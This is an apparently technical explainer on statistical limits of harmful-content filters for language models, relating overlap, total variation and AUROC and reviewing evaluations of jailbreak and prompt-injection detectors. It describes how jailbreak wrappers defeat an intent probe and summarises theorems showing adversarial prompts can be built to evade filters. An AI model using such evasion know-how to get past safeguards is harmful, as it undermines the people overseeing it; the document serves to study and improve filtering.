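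*A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient* (Komaba, Johno and Nakamoto, 2022) explains what is lost with a single threshold. One cut divides the score axis into two parts, and the smaller of the two groups' shares in each part can be added to give a total. The smallest total that any single cut can give is 1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. (When $J$ is never negative, this distance is also the largest $J$.) In the example, cutting at 1.57 gives $0.700 + 0.058 = 0.758$. Adding a second cut at −1.57 lowers the total to $0.058 + 0.400 + 0.058 = 0.516$, which is the overlap. In general, if the density curves cross $N$ times, $N$ cuts are enough to recover the overlap.

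Extra cuts can make a test less able to detect a difference when the distributions are known only from a sample. Komaba and colleagues used simulations to compare how often one-cut and two-cut tests could tell two distributions apart. The two-cut test did better when the means were equal and the standard deviations were 1 and 1.1. The one-cut test did better when the standard deviations were equal and the means differed by 0.2, probably because the second cut only fitted noise.

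Two normal curves with different means and standard deviations cross twice, but the second crossing often hardly matters because it can be far out in a tail. If harmful scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, the curves cross at 1.09 and at −4.29. Also flagging scores below −4.29 would raise $J$ by less than 0.00001. *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* (2025) gives a three-group example with a small but visible gap. On a scale from 1 to 3, the area under the highest of the three curves is 2.25, and the best pair of thresholds reaches 2.20.

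The gap could be large for a safety score only loosely connected with harm, such as perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Gibberish attack prompts score very high, but fluent harmful prompts can score within or even below the benign range, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out. Human raters can produce the same pattern. According to *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013), a badly shaped ROC curve implies that a radiologist gives some images with disease high ratings and others lower ratings than images without disease. A filter trained mostly on plainly worded requests might likewise give its lowest scores to harmful requests written in code.

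The operator can fix this by ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio instead of the raw score. Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018) argue in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* that ROC curves should always be built this way. In the example, the ratio depends only on how far a score is from 0, so the operator can take the absolute value of each score and use one threshold. This raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.795. The operator needs to know the ratio at each score, which in practice means estimating it from data.

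### The overlap ignores which group scores higher

Swapping $f_0$ and $f_1$ leaves $\min\{f_0, f_1\}$ unchanged. If the harmful inputs in the running example had mean 0 and the benign ones had mean 2, the overlap would still be 0.317, but a filter with its threshold at 1 would flag 84% of benign inputs and 16% of harmful ones. The filter's $J$ would be −0.683 and the score's AUROC would be 0.079. An AUROC that low means the score still separates the classes but ranks them backwards. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) makes the same point about probes under attack.

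A score can rank examples correctly for one question and in reverse for another. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a score for harmful intent computed from a language model's internal activity. It separated harmful from benign requests well, with an AUROC of 0.936. They then put 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers, text meant to get a model to comply, and 27 of them drew a harmful reply from a Llama model. At ranking those 27 successes above the 73 failures, the same score had an AUROC of 0.220, which means it usually ranked a failure above a success.

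A filter that blocked high scores, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of about 5%, stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. The score detected intent, as it was trained to do. Someone who looked only at the overlap between successful and failed attacks would have seen two fairly distinct groups and might have wrongly concluded that the filter was good at stopping the successful ones.

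### Bounds on the AUROC

The overlap doesn't determine the AUROC, but it does limit it from both sides.

For the upper limit, start from the fact that no threshold has a $J$ above TV. The detection rate is therefore at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1 either. The highest ROC curve that satisfies both conditions starts at a detection rate of TV on the left edge, runs parallel to the diagonal until it hits the top, and stays there. It misses only a right-angled triangle in the top left corner of the unit square. The two short sides of the triangle have length $1-\text{TV}$, which is the overlap, so

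$$\text{AUROC} \le 1-\frac{\text{OVL}^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and used it in a disputed argument that AI-written text will become harder to detect. The proof works for any two distributions. Shapiro (1999) had already derived limits on the AUROC in *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve*. According to *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021), the upper limit has the same form, with $\sqrt{1-\text{BC}^2}$ in place of TV. TV is never larger than $\sqrt{1-\text{BC}^2}$, so Shapiro's limit is never tighter. In the running example, it is 0.979, compared with 0.950 from TV.

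The lower limit applies only if the filter ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, or by a score that rises with it. Lowering the threshold past a score $s$ adds $f_1(s)\,ds$ to the detection rate and $f_0(s)\,ds$ to the false-positive rate, so the slope of the ROC curve there is the likelihood ratio $f_1(s)/f_0(s)$. A filter that ranks by this ratio flags inputs with the highest ratios first, so its curve gets flatter as the threshold falls, which makes it concave. *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence* (2024) notes that this curve is the best possible.

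A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. This one passes through the bottom left corner, the top right corner, and a point at height TV above the diagonal. The area under the two lines that join these points is half the square plus a triangle of area $\text{TV}/2$. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{1+\text{TV}}{2} = 1-\frac{\text{OVL}}{2}$$

which is also the best possible balanced accuracy. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, state the same lower limit as $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\text{TV}$. The two versions agree if their TV is the whole area between the curves, twice the distance used here.

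In the running example, the limits on AUROC are 0.841 and 0.950, and the true AUROC is 0.921. In the example with two tails, the limits are 0.742 and 0.867. Ranking by the likelihood ratio gives an AUROC of 0.795, which is within this range, while ranking by the raw score gives 0.5, which is far below it.

Cutting the running example's scores at 1 and keeping only the yes-or-no verdict gives an ROC curve made of two straight lines, with an AUROC of 0.841, the lowest that the overlap allows. The earlier pair of evenly spread scores, benign from 0 to 2 and harmful from 1 to 3, has an AUROC of 0.875, the highest possible with an overlap of 0.5.

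Turned around, the limits give the overlaps that are possible for a reported AUROC, as long as the likelihood ratio rises with the score:

| AUROC | Smallest possible OVL | OVL for two bell curves of equal spread | Largest possible OVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With an AUROC of 0.99 and equal base rates, the smallest possible error could be anywhere from 1% to 7%. If the likelihood ratio doesn't rise with the score, the upper bound on the overlap still holds but the lower bound doesn't. The upper bound also holds for a reversed score if we replace the AUROC with 1 minus its value. Luo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.220 becomes 0.780, so the overlap between their successful and failed attacks was at most 0.66.

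### Why the two measures can disagree

Baranovski shows that the AUROC is $\frac{1}{2}$ plus an average of $J$ over all thresholds, with equal weight on flagging the top 1% of inputs, the top 2%, and so on up to all of them. When the likelihood ratio rises with the score, $1-\text{OVL}$ is the maximum of $J$ over those thresholds. One filter can easily have a higher maximum $J$ than another but a lower average.

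Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, treat the best balanced error rate and the best AUROC as separate quantities and give a formula for each. The first is half the overlap. Written with score densities, the second is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{best}} = 1-\frac{1}{2}\iint \min\{f_1(s)f_0(s'),\; f_0(s)f_1(s')\}\,ds\,ds'$$

The double integral is also an overlap, but for pairs of inputs. The best AUROC is the highest possible success rate at telling which is which when given one benign and one harmful input in random order. In the running example, the overlap for pairs is 0.157, so the best AUROC is about $1-0.157/2$, or 0.921. A filter's task is harder because inputs arrive one at a time, without the information that exactly one of two is harmful.

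Here is a pair of filters, C and D, that the two measures rank in opposite orders:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | OVL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter C, benign | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.800 |
| Filter C, harmful | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | | |
| Filter D, benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Filter D, harmful | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |

C has the smaller overlap, but D has the higher AUROC. With 100 inputs of each kind, C makes 40 mistakes at best and D makes 50. The two measures disagree even though neither filter has a backwards score or an extra crossing. C is better for an operator who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad and sees harmful and benign inputs equally often. D is better for one who must avoid false alarms, because it can catch half of the harmful inputs without flagging any benign ones.

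The AUROC isn't a reliable guide to that second choice either. Filters A and B from earlier, which both had an overlap of 0.5, have AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.77. Yet when 10% of inputs were harmful, B's smallest possible error was half of A's. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two ROC curves with the same area. If the false-positive rate has to stay below 10%, one curve allows a detection rate of 80% and the other only 50%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds that safety detectors with similar AUROCs can also have very different detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

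## Whether the ceiling binds one score, the whole input or everything known

The running example has an overlap of 0.317, so any rule based on its scores gets at least 15.9% of inputs wrong when the two groups are equally common. That limit applies only to rules that use nothing but those scores. Another classifier might separate the groups better using the same texts. An operator who knows who sent a text, or what else that person has sent, might do better still.

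### Turning an input into a score

Texts have an overlap of their own, before any classifier scores them. Let $P_0(x)$ be the probability that a benign input is exactly the text $x$, and let $P_1(x)$ be the same for a harmful input. Then

$$\text{OVL}_{\text{inputs}} = \sum_x \min\{P_0(x), P_1(x)\}$$

where the sum runs over every possible text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, uses the same sum for human and AI-written essays. Half of it is the smallest error that any classifier can reach from the text alone, when the groups are equally common. Nobody can calculate it for real traffic, because there are far too many possible texts.

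A classifier turns each text $x$ into a score $g(x)$. The data-processing inequality, applied to total variation distance, states that this step can't move the two groups further apart. To prove it, take any rule that flags the scores in some set $B$. Flagging every text whose score lies in $B$ catches exactly the same inputs, so each rule about scores is also a rule about texts. The best rule about texts must be at least as good as the best rule about scores:

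$$\text{TV}_{\text{scores}} = \max_B \bigl|P_1(g(x)\in B) - P_0(g(x)\in B)\bigr| \;\le\; \max_A |P_1(A)-P_0(A)| = \text{TV}_{\text{inputs}}$$

Since the overlap is $1-\text{TV}$, the overlap of the scores is at least as large as the overlap of the inputs.

Some filters are partly random, such as a language model judge that may give the same text different verdicts on different runs. The inequality still holds, because flagging a text at random, like flagging a score at random, never beats the best fixed rule.

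To see how much a score can lose, suppose that users can send only four texts:

| Text | Benign | Harmful | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a poison, asks about treatment | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Names a poison, asks how to hide it | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Names no poison, asks about treatment | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Names no poison, asks how to hide something | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

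The distributions of benign and harmful texts have an overlap of 0.30, so the best possible classifier gets 15% wrong when the two classes are equally common. A filter that checks only for the name of a poison gives a positive score to 45% of benign inputs and 70% of harmful ones. The overlap of its score distributions is $0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75$, so its smallest possible error is 37.5%. A filter that checks only whether the user wants to hide something gives a positive score to 10% of benign inputs and 80% of harmful ones. The overlap of its score distributions is $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$, the same as for the full texts.

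Both filters return a single yes or no, but the one that checks for hiding happens to split the texts exactly where the likelihood ratio passes 1. Schnell notes that, in general, the exact likelihood ratio keeps all the information needed for the best decision, while a cruder score can reduce the separation between the classes but not increase it.

A filter's measured overlap is therefore only an upper limit on the overlap of its inputs. Someone who had tested only the poison filter would know that the texts overlap by at most 0.75, but could not tell from its scores that the true figure was 0.30. A high measured overlap may mean that the groups are hard to tell apart, or just that the classifier is bad.

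### Why processing still helps in practice

Engineers often process data before they classify it, for example by removing noise from a photograph. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show that this can help when a classifier has to learn from a limited number of examples, even though the inequality seems to make it pointless. They prove this for one simple classifier and test the idea on several image classifiers.

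In their model, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and each group follows a bell curve in $d$ dimensions with the same spread. The classifier estimates the mean of each group from $N$ training examples and assigns a new input to the group with the nearer estimate. With unlimited examples this would be the best possible rule. The processing step shortens the list from $d$ numbers to $k$ while keeping the two true means equally far apart. If $\sqrt{S}$ is half the distance between the means, in standard deviations, the error before processing is approximately

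$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{d}{2SN}+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

After processing, $k$ replaces $d$, which makes the error smaller for every finite $N$. Setting $S$ to 1 puts the means as far apart as in the running example, and the formula gives these error rates:

| Training examples per group | 2,000 numbers per input | 1,000 numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.2% | 34.2% |
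| 1,000 | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| 100,000 | 16.0% | 15.9% |

The discarded numbers contain no information about which group an input belongs to. A classifier built from the true means would give them no weight, so dropping them can't lower the Bayes error of 15.9%. But a classifier trained on only 100 examples estimates their means badly, which adds noise to every decision. Turgeman and Tirer also found gains on noisy photographs when they cleaned or encoded the images before training a classifier. As they added training images, the gains first grew and then shrank.

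Activation probes may benefit in a similar way. If a language model's activations depend only on the text, the activations overlap at least as much as the texts do. A probe trained on a few thousand labelled examples may still beat a classifier trained from scratch on the same examples, because the language model has already learned to represent much of what the text means.

### Context and credentials

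Ignoring a fact is also a form of processing, so it can't lower the overlap. The overlap for a text and a fact about its sender is therefore no higher than the overlap for the text alone.

Suppose that benign and harmful users send identical texts, with the same frequencies. The overlap of the texts is 1, and no classifier that reads only the text can beat a coin toss at equal base rates. Now suppose that 90% of benign users and 10% of harmful users hold a credential, such as a confirmed post at a research institute:

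| | Benign users | Harmful users | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No credential | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The overlap falls from 1 to 0.2, and the smallest possible error falls from 50% to 10%.

A rule can also combine credentials with a score. In the running example, if the score and the credential are independent within each group, the overlap falls from 0.317 to 0.140. The best rule uses a threshold of about 2.10 for users with a credential and −0.10 for users without one. This lowers the error rate from 15.9% to 7.0% but treats benign users very unequally, flagging 1.8% of inputs from those with a credential and 54% from those without.

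The fact has to be one that a harmful user can't easily fake. A user who types "I am a nurse" has only changed the text, and the overlap of the texts already includes that. If half of harmful users got the credential, the overlap in the table would be 0.6 instead of 0.2.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for using verified facts of this kind. For many requests, the same answer could be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it and why. A filter that uses only content will therefore refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones, wherever its threshold is set. Existing systems also consider context, but they mostly infer it from the request, which the user wrote.

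Under Wybitul's proposal, a classifier sorts the model's answers into risk categories, and the system checks whether the user has the credentials for that category. Most uses need no verification. Access to advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity requires an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for the institution. If the classifier is confident that an unverified user's answer belongs in a restricted category, the system refuses and explains which verification is missing. In borderline cases, it lets the answer through and logs it for review. The system refuses clearly harmful requests even from verified users.

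Wybitul acknowledges that this would raise privacy concerns, give people unequal access, and annoy users whose requests the classifier wrongly put in a restricted category. An independent researcher with no institution would be among the 10% of benign users without a credential in the table above. Wybitul expects better verification and better classifiers to reduce these problems, but leaves open which credentials and categories to use. The proposal includes no measurements of how many legitimate or malicious users would qualify, and the fall in overlap depends on both numbers.

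An operator can also ask for more information. Schnell compares a detector that receives a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question after hearing the last answer. Each questioning strategy produces its own pair of distributions over complete conversations, with its own TV. The best strategy has the largest TV, and letting later questions depend on earlier answers can't reduce that maximum. A chatbot could likewise ask what the user wants the information for, but this helps only if honest users and liars tend to answer differently.

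### Several inputs from one sender

Operators who count flags against an account, as OpenAI does, already use more than one input to judge a sender. Suppose that every input from a harmful sender is harmful, every input from a benign sender is benign, and the scores are independent. In the running example, the likelihood ratio for $n$ scores is the product of the separate ratios:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{2s_i-2} = e^{2(s_1+\dots+s_n)-2n}$$

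This is greater than 1 exactly when the average score is greater than 1, so the operator needs only the average. Its two means are still 0 and 2, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The distance between the means is therefore $2\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, and

$$\text{OVL}_n = 2\,\Phi(-\sqrt{n})$$

| Independent scores from one sender | OVL | Bayes error at equal base rates |
|---|---|---|
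| 1 | 0.317 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.157 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 0.046 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.1% |

Combining independent scores lowers the overlap for other distributions too. For $n$ independent scores, each with Bhattacharyya coefficient BC, $\text{OVL}_n \le \text{BC}^n$. If the two distributions differ at all, BC is less than 1, so the overlap shrinks towards 0 exponentially as $n$ grows.

Scores from one person are rarely independent. A toxicologist may ask many questions about poisons, and all of them will score fairly high for the same innocent reason. Suppose any two scores from the same sender have a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The average of $n$ scores then has a variance of $(1+0.5(n-1))/n$, which never falls below 0.5. Four scores reduce the overlap only to 0.206, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 0.157, the same as two independent scores. If all the scores repeat the first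 one, the overlap stays at 0.317.

Most of a harmful sender's inputs may be harmless. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is harmful, the sender's scores have density $(1-\varepsilon)f_0+\varepsilon f_1$. This differs from $f_0$ by $\varepsilon(f_1-f_0)$, so the TV for one input is $\varepsilon$ times the TV between $f_0$ and $f_1$. In the running example, the overlap for one input rises from 0.317 to 0.932 when one input in ten is harmful.

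*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses this kind of dilution. Its method tests whether the model's internal activations on a batch of incoming prompts differ from its activations on a reference set with no attacks. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. Because a batch may contain prompts from many people, a positive result doesn't identify the attacker by itself.

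Pooling also takes time. An operator who waits for a fourth request has already answered three, which may be acceptable for spam but not for a request that could do serious damage on its own.

### The dispute over detecting AI-written text

Researchers who study AI-written text have already argued over whether a small total variation distance between human-written and AI-written texts makes detection impossible. The same mathematics applies to harmful-content classifiers.

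Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection would get harder as language models improved. Their bound limits even the best detector to an AUROC below 0.7 if TV is less than 0.2. They also considered a plagiarism detector that must catch 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly accuse at most 1% of human authors. The detection rate can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, so this detector needs a TV of at least 0.89, or an overlap of at most 0.11.

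The bound is a theorem, but the prediction also assumes that better models lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments. They first trained small neural networks of different sizes to imitate artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks had smaller TVs. They then compared web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Estimating TV directly for real text was impractical, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and estimated TV between the sequences of groups instead. This estimate fell as the models got larger.

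The GPT-2 result is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it, because it is based on the total variation distance (TV) between texts whose tokens have been replaced with groups. By the data-processing inequality, this replacement can't increase the TV, but it can reduce it a lot. The TV between the grouped sequences could therefore fall while the TV between the original texts stays close to 1.

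Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. If the posts are independent, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows, unless the human and AI distributions are identical. They conclude that the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$ from a single-sample TV of $\delta$ is of the order

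$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. For example, suppose the evidence from each text follows two bell curves of equal spread with a TV of 0.1. The plagiarism detector would then need about 160 independent texts to reduce the overlap to 0.11. With a TV of 0.01 for each text, it would need about 16,000.

They also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. When a simple classifier judged two texts from the same source together instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. In another test, they estimated TV from word sequences of increasing length, and the best possible AUROC rose from 58% for single words to 97% for sequences of six. That rise is probably exaggerated, because most six-word sequences occur only once in 500 passages, so even two collections by the same author would seem to have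 little in common.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the reply. Sentences in one essay share a topic and an author, and each token depends on the ones before it. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, call it "quite unrealistic" to treat a model's probabilities for successive tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

Chakraborty and colleagues do have a second theorem for dependent samples. It divides the samples into groups, such as the sentences on one topic, and assumes that different groups are independent. Group $j$ contains $c_j$ samples with dependence $\rho_j$, from 0 for none to 1 for complete dependence. The required number of samples then includes an extra term of the order

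$$\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_j (c_j-1)\rho_j$$

If the groups stay small and the dependence is weak, collecting more groups still works. But if everything a person writes belongs to one group, each new sample increases $c_j$ and the number of samples required. The operator may then never have enough, as in the example with correlated scores.

Some later work doesn't assume that tokens are independent. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) tests whether a particular language model wrote a text, and allows each token to depend on all earlier ones. Both kinds of error still fall exponentially as the text gets longer, provided that the alternative source remains distinguishable from that model. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) also allows for dependent tokens when it sets its detection threshold. Dependence between tokens therefore doesn't rule out reliable detection, as long as new text keeps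 adding evidence.

Mixed authorship makes the task harder. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) considers $k$ independent texts of $n$ sequences each, in which a share $\alpha$ of the machine's writing looks human. The error probabilities in its proof are at most

$$e^{-(1-\alpha)^2\delta^2 kn/2}$$

If half of a machine's writing looks human, the detector needs four times as much text to give the same guarantee. The same applies when a sender hides harmful requests among harmless ones.

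The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both arguments, and later authors still disagree about what they imply. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) treats detection as a success that will end once models imitate human writing closely enough. Schnell sees no contradiction, because one argument is about distributions moving closer together and the other is about how much evidence is needed to exploit the remaining difference. He adds that a longer text can't make the best classifier worse, but that its error is guaranteed to approach zero only under further assumptions.

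Schnell is right that the theorems are compatible. The practical disagreement is about how fast the total variation distance shrinks and how much independent text a detector can get. A teacher with one essay is much closer to the case Sadasivan and colleagues describe, while a platform with years of posts is closer to the one Chakraborty and colleagues describe. A misuse filter may face both, since it has to judge a new user's first request alone but can judge an old account on its history.

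### Filters with limited computing power

A small overlap between inputs means that a good rule exists, but there may be no practical filter that can apply it. The best rule compares $P_1(x)$ with $P_0(x)$ for each text, and that comparison could take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

Cryptography provides an extreme example. A pseudorandom generator takes a short random string, called a seed, and stretches it into a longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000. There are at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs, while a truly random string could be any of $2^{1000}$. Each string that the generator can produce adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the overlap between the two sources, so

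$$\text{OVL} \le 2^{128}\times 2^{-1000} = 2^{-872}$$

With unlimited time, anyone could try every seed and tell the sources apart almost perfectly. But cryptographers believe that, for a good generator, no efficient program does noticeably better than guessing, so the overlap is effectively 1 for such a program.

Three overlaps therefore need separating:

$$\text{OVL}_{\text{inputs}} \;\le\; \text{OVL}_{\text{best efficient classifier}} \;\le\; \text{OVL}_{\text{this classifier}}$$

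Better training can close the gap on the right, but closing the gap on the left requires more computing power or a faster method.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a gap of this kind can defeat misuse filters. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach a language model. Take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. Then there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts that takes about as long to run as the innocent source, with these properties:

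- The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several designs, but the security of each depends on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. The filter may learn from data and from the model's answers during training, but it can't see the model's internal workings when it is in use.

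The theorem proves that at least one such model exists, and Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that its behaviour may be contrived. In the 2026 version, they argue that one example is enough, because a regulator who imposes an outside filter needs it to work for every model. That is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show how often filters fail on the models that companies deploy. A filter could still catch nearly all the harmful prompts that real users send.

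The difference in speed is more realistic. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the same condition, that the filter must use substantially less computation than the model it guards. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots, and that a bigger filter would be slower and more expensive. The 2025 version also contains theorems that cover every filter whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input's length, including filters slower than the model. These theorems require the model to share a secret with the attacker or to have a public encryption key that the attacker can use.

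Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. In the theorem's setting, neither the model nor the filter can directly measure how harmful an answer is. They acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize in the answer. So the result matters most for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan, and much less for plainly dangerous instructions.

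These theorems don't cover activation probes, because the probes use the model's own computation. Wybitul proposes going further by building the classifier into the model, as a small module that learns only from examples in one risk category. When the module switches on, the system would check the user's credentials. This would avoid the gap between a powerful model and a weaker filter, but Wybitul says the design is theoretical and still needs testing in large models. Operators could also run a separate filter as powerful as the model itself. Ball and colleagues object that operators would then have to make sure the filter was safe too.

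## What published evaluations of harmful-content filters measure

Evaluations of harmful-content filters usually report how a filter did at one threshold. They give its detection rate, its false-positive rate, or one number that combines the two. The overlap describes the scores before anyone chooses a threshold, so most published results only limit it:

| What an evaluation reports | What follows about the overlap |
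|---|---|
| Detection rate and false-positive rate at one threshold | At most $1-J$ |
| Accuracy, with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs | At most twice the error rate |
| F1 score, with equal numbers | At most $2/\text{F1}-2$ |
| AUROC | At most $\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}$, and at least $2(1-\text{AUROC})$ if the likelihood ratio rises with the score |
| The full ROC curve | Its exact value |
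| Every input's score and label | An estimate |
| Calibration error | Nothing |
| Refusal rate on real traffic | Nothing |

The AUROC limits are the earlier ones turned around. The full curve is enough because its slope is the likelihood ratio. If $R(u)$ is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of $u$, then

$$\text{OVL} = \int_0^1 \min\{1, R'(u)\}\,du$$

These statements are about true rates, and a test on a few hundred inputs only estimates those.

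### Verdicts on a fixed set of inputs

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran 33 filters from 17 developers on the same inputs. Some were moderation models, such as Llama Guard 4, and others were general chatbots prompted to act as judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test of harmful requests had 100 requests in each of 11 harm categories, plus 300 benign ones. The researchers wrote some of the harmful requests themselves, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with a language model.

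They also tested filters on model replies, on jailbreaks, and on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into text the model will read. Here are some of the results, with $1-J$ added:

| Filter | Task | Detection rate | False-positive rate | $1-J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.051 |
| Ministral 3B | Harmful replies | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.108 |
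| GPT-5.2 | Jailbreaks | 90.5% | 15.9% | 0.254 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jailbreaks | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.261 |
| Lakera Guard | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.866 |
| Lakera Guard | Prompt injections | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.188 |
| PIGuard | Prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.082 |

The last column is the false-positive rate plus the miss rate. This sum equals the overlap of the yes-or-no verdicts as long as the filter flags a larger share of harmful inputs than of benign ones. The scores behind the verdicts overlap by at most this much, because merging scores into verdicts never lowers the overlap.

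Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate on both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but PIGuard made fewer mistakes on injections overall. On jailbreaks, Lakera Guard flagged most of the benign prompts, which were harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers. Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialized detectors react to the form of an attack rather than the user's request. Lakera Guard's value of 0.866 is close to the 1 that random flagging would give, but it is only an upper limit on the overlap of its scores. A higher threshold might have separated harmful and benign prompts much better.

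The test of harmful requests leaves out borderline cases, which probably makes the overlap smaller than it would be on real traffic. The source of the examples also affected the results. In the first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful inputs and clearly outperformed the other filters, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic examples. After the researchers had those examples paraphrased, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other filter's rate changed much.

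Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven existing benchmarks into one test. Each supplies about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, and the model has to decide whether to flag each one. The benchmarks keep their own definitions of harm, which range from requests for dangerous help to insults aimed at a group and immoral acts. Four of the general-purpose models did as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Miss rate | $1-J$ |
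|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.347 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.412 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.925 |

Llama flagged most of the benign items, while OLMo missed most of the harmful ones. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, as Hu points out, but it can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the overlap. If the harmful and benign groups are the same size, that limit is twice the error rate, which equals $1-J$. If they differ in size, dividing the error rate by the smaller group's share of the items gives a looser limit.

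Hu also recorded the probability that each model gave to the answer "flag". All six general-purpose models were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied. Dividing each model's log-odds by a single fitted number reduced this calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the overlap. A filter can therefore be badly calibrated and still separate the groups well, or the reverse.

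The individual confidence scores are public. Anyone could use them to estimate the overlap for these models without running the models again.

### What an F1 score hides

The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful. It is the harmonic mean of the two. When the groups are the same size,

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{1+\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}}$$

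and rearranging this gives

$$\frac{2}{\text{F1}}-2 = \frac{1-J}{\text{TPR}} \;\ge\; 1-J \;\ge\; \text{OVL}$$

An F1 of 0.9 means the overlap is at most 0.22, and an F1 of 0.8 means it is at most 0.5. An F1 of 0.67 puts no limit on the overlap, because a filter that flags everything also scores 0.67.

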